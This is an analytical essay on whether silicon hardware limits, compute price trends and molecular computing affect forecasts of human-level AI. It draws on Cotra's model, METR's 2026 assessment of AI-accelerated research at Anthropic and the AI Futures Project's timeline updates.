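Yudkowsky's doubling argument requires hardware to keep improving forever, but silicon has about eight doublings of efficiency left. In his argument, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the eighth would take less than six days. If improvement stopped there, computing power would stay finite, but his four-year timetable would be only about six days shorter.

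The pace of those last doublings is a bigger problem than their number, because nobody can design, print, package and install a new generation of chips in six days. If a generation takes at least a year, however fast its designers think, the first two doublings still take two years and one year, but the other six take a year each. The total then rises from four years to nine. If the minimum is two years, the eight doublings take 16 years and growth never accelerates.

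Software has more room to improve than silicon and needs no factories. Forethought considered 12 orders of magnitude of improvement possible for software, which is about 40 doublings, five times as many as silicon has left. The part of the doubling argument that still holds is therefore mostly about software.

### What Cotra assumed about prices

The first forecasts based on the brain's processing power depended almost entirely on hardware. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg both expected it in the late 2020s.

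Cotra's 2020 model added spending, algorithms and the cost of training, but kept the trend in the price of computation at its centre. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, that the price would halve every 2.5 years, and that a dollar would not buy more than 10²⁴ FLOP this century.

The cost of electricity alone would keep silicon below that cap. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules. At Ho and colleagues' ceiling, that is enough for about 10²² operations in FP16 or 1.7 × 10²³ in FP4, even if the chips are free. To reach the cap, engineers would need much cheaper power or a different kind of computer.

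Hadshar, in a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra as betting that hardware prices would eventually fall below what foreseeable silicon improvements allow. Cotra named optical computing as the nearest possibility, with three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing further off. The passage does not mention molecular electronics. She also thought that, of her estimates, those for hardware prices were "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed any hardware experts about them.

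The cap hardly affects her date, however. Her median year was 2050, when her trend gives about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar. The trend does not reach silicon's FP16 limit until about 2061.

How fast prices fall matters more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an outstanding record, expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years. Over 25 years, that would make computing about 70 times cheaper, while Cotra's figure of 2.5 years would make it about 1,000 times cheaper. Hadshar reports that with the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model gave a 35 percent chance that enough computing for transformative AI would be available by 2070. With Cotra's own figures, it gave a 46 percent chance by 2050.

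The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that AI seems on course to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption did not matter much. Cotra's estimates of how fast spending and prices would change were roughly right, and her main error was about algorithms. When John Crox put measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

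At those rates, the forecast now depends little on better chips. Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, which together multiply effective computing by about 10.7 a year. The table removes one source of growth at a time, assuming that better price-performance contributes 1.4-fold a year.

| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Years to gain a factor of 1,000 |
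|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| Everything except chips | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Chips and algorithms, with flat spending and run length | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Algorithms alone | 3.0 | 6.3 |

If silicon stopped improving tomorrow while budgets kept growing, a gain that would have taken three years would take about six months longer. The delay would be 18 months if budgets had already stopped growing.

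### If computing grows more slowly

The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when computing slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that their improvement slows too. It forecasts the "time horizon" of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

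In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms only by running experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find. After a while, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth in computing for experiments. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, everything depends on one quantity:

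growth rate of the horizon = constant × growth rate of computing

Halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the horizon. Suppose computing now grows fivefold a year, and that growth slows to 1.5-fold, about what better chips provide on a fixed budget. On a logarithmic scale, that is a quarter of the previous growth, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 28 months. If chips also stopped improving, progress would eventually stop.

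Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in size. The horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider the test decisive.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Both delays come entirely from slower spending growth, because the researchers assumed chips would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate.

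*Slowdown After 2028* argues for a longer delay. It projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. The same growth that took about six years after the release of ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. Natural text for training would run out at about the time the slowdown began. If AI had not crossed the crucial thresholds by then, it might take decades more to do so.

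Silicon's efficiency limit matters most if budgets and power stop growing. Suppose they stop in 2030. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years from the H100 onward, chips could then still become about 35 times more efficient, and they would reach the limit by 2044. That remaining gain is only a little more than the 25-fold increase in training compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4. A device that exceeded the limit could bring human-level AI forward by years, if it were ready.

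But Epoch AI sees no sign that growth must stop so soon. Its *AI 2030* argues that computing, investment and energy can all follow their trends until 2030. It counts a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons they might not. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects its data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth slows only from threefold to 2.5-fold a year.

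### Ord's slowdown

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Ord thought developers could increase the computing used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it equalled that used for the initial training on text, and then perhaps tenfold again. After that, further increases would multiply the cost of the whole training run. He also thought reinforcement learning helped mainly with tasks whose answers a computer can check, so benchmark scores had begun to overstate the models' abilities.

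This is because large increases in computing improve a model's quality only slightly. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing. At that rate, the whole 207-fold improvement left in silicon would reduce the error by only 23 percent. A computer near the Landauer limit would be about a million times as efficient as the chips of 2025, which would halve the error once. So if Ord is right, molecular hardware would help only a little.

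*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would continue even without new ways to scale. Algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective computing grows tenfold every 1.6 years, even if investment stays at a constant share of the economy. Without hardware improvements, each tenfold gain would take 2.1 years. The reply gives no reason why algorithms should improve as fast when experiments stop growing, an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues reject.

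Ord also expected a little slowing during 2026, and here there is already some evidence.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. Since October 2025, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of the assessment.

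The cause of the faster progress matters more here than its rate. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress can double its pace in the long run only if growth in computing does too. METR's finding counts against the idea that research labour makes no difference, but it does not quite refute the model, which also includes computing for experiments, and that may have grown faster.

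There are good reasons to be cautious about the number itself. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. One person, looking only at the public models, saw a single jump and no change in the underlying rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, doubted this reading but treated it as reasonable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

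A rough calculation shows how chips could still be holding the research back. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Suppose AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and that half of normal progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up. Software must then be improving 2.4 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share x of the research 12-fold and leaves the rest alone, then:

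(1 − x) + x/12 = 1/2.4, so x ≈ 0.64

The other 36 percent, which would include waiting for experiments, limits software progress to about 2.75 times its old rate. Overall progress could then rise only from 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true gain is fourfold, x is 0.78 and overall progress could reach 2.75 times the old rate. So the more the employees overestimate their gain, the further better AI could speed up progress without more chips.

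This calculation compares a figure for the newest model with an average over the year, and it assumes that AI helps only by making researchers faster. AI that chose better experiments would learn more from the same chips and could exceed either limit. METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### How the newest forecasts treat chips

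The AI Futures Project's model allows for both views. Chips limit the number of experiments, but AI can make each one more valuable through better "research taste", the group's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Training compute grows more slowly in later years, which gives the forecasts a long tail, as a member explained in the AI Futures Project's replies to readers. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10 percent chance by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032, and 90 percent by 2085.

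In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These revisions came mainly from faster progress on METR's coding tasks and had almost nothing to do with hardware.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the speed-up was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 at full automation, and that its excess over 1 would double every five months. The excess must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This calculation, which does not include the supply of chips, puts full automation around May 2028.

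A change to the full model in August gave chips a larger role. Before then, the model assumed that a better algorithm improved the AI immediately. It now simulates the training run a developer needs to apply the algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A software-led takeoff can happen without new chips, but its speed still depends on how long existing chips take to train each new AI system.

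In November, after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They interpreted METR's figures as showing a 1.7-fold speedup in AI progress. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecaster's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and says he thinks some people are overreacting.

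A forecast that moves by a year or more after one heavily redacted report is not very stable, but the conclusion that it doesn't depend on molecular computing is much more secure. A new TSMC process takes five to seven years to reach high volume, so even a company that began today with a working molecular switch would not have chips in quantity before about 2031. Anyone who expects human-level AI before then is therefore expecting it to run on silicon.

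### AI first, molecules later

In Bostrom's 1998 argument about uploading, nanotechnology would come before AI, so nobody would have to write the software for a superhuman mind. Since then developers have made great progress on software, while nobody has built a general assembler. If that continues, AI will have the chance to design molecular computers, and when molecular computing arrives will depend on when AI does.

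AI researchers would not start with the molecular-speed laboratory that Bostrom gave his uploads. They could simulate candidate devices on silicon and discard most of the bad ones. But someone would still have to build and test devices, given the National Research Council's doubts about predicting the performance of atomically precise manufacturing.

How long it takes to develop a working molecular circuit depends on how many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. If it takes 200 successive rounds of a week each, development lasts nearly four years, and faster thinking between rounds hardly shortens it. If AI plans so well that 20 rounds are enough, development takes less than five months. More laboratories help only if testing many variants at once reduces the number of rounds. Single-molecule experiments suit such parallel testing fairly well, since etching a molecule-sized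 gap in graphene takes only minutes.

Getting molecular chips into mass production would take years, even with AI's help. Suppose an AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, already has a working molecular switch, and halves the five to seven years TSMC takes to reach high-volume production. Molecular chips would then reach that stage in 2030 or 2031. If the AI cannot shorten that time, they would reach it between 2033 and 2035. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a switch, so these are closer to the earliest plausible dates than to a forecast. Devices that existing factories could add to silicon wafers, such as transistors with atomically thin channels, would probably come sooner.

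The AI Futures Project leaves the automation of hardware research out of its model, and its members adjust for it by judgment. According to the project, Halstead wrote in August that including it would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". Lifland had already raised the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from 43 to 60 percent in December, partly because a year might be long enough for automated hardware work to have a large effect. That work need not involve molecular computers, because AI engineers can also get more computing quickly by designing better silicon chips and building more factories of a kind that already works. Molecular devices would have to beat that option, and they are most likely to do so once power is scarce, because reversible molecular circuits might do more with each joule.

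Self-replicating machines would remove the delay of building factories. A molecular machine that copied itself once a day would have a billion descendants in a month, which is why Leitl's 1998 scenario was so fast. Copying could be that quick if such a machine is possible. Building the first one would be the slow part, because its makers would have to use today's tools and find out by experiment why the early versions fail.

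New kinds of hardware could still arrive before human-level AI, as the early forecasters expected. If spending stalls around 2030 and AI research stalls with it, human engineers will have decades to work on new devices. Someone who expects human-level AI after 2050 therefore has much more reason to include new hardware in the forecast than someone who expects it in 2027 or 2035.
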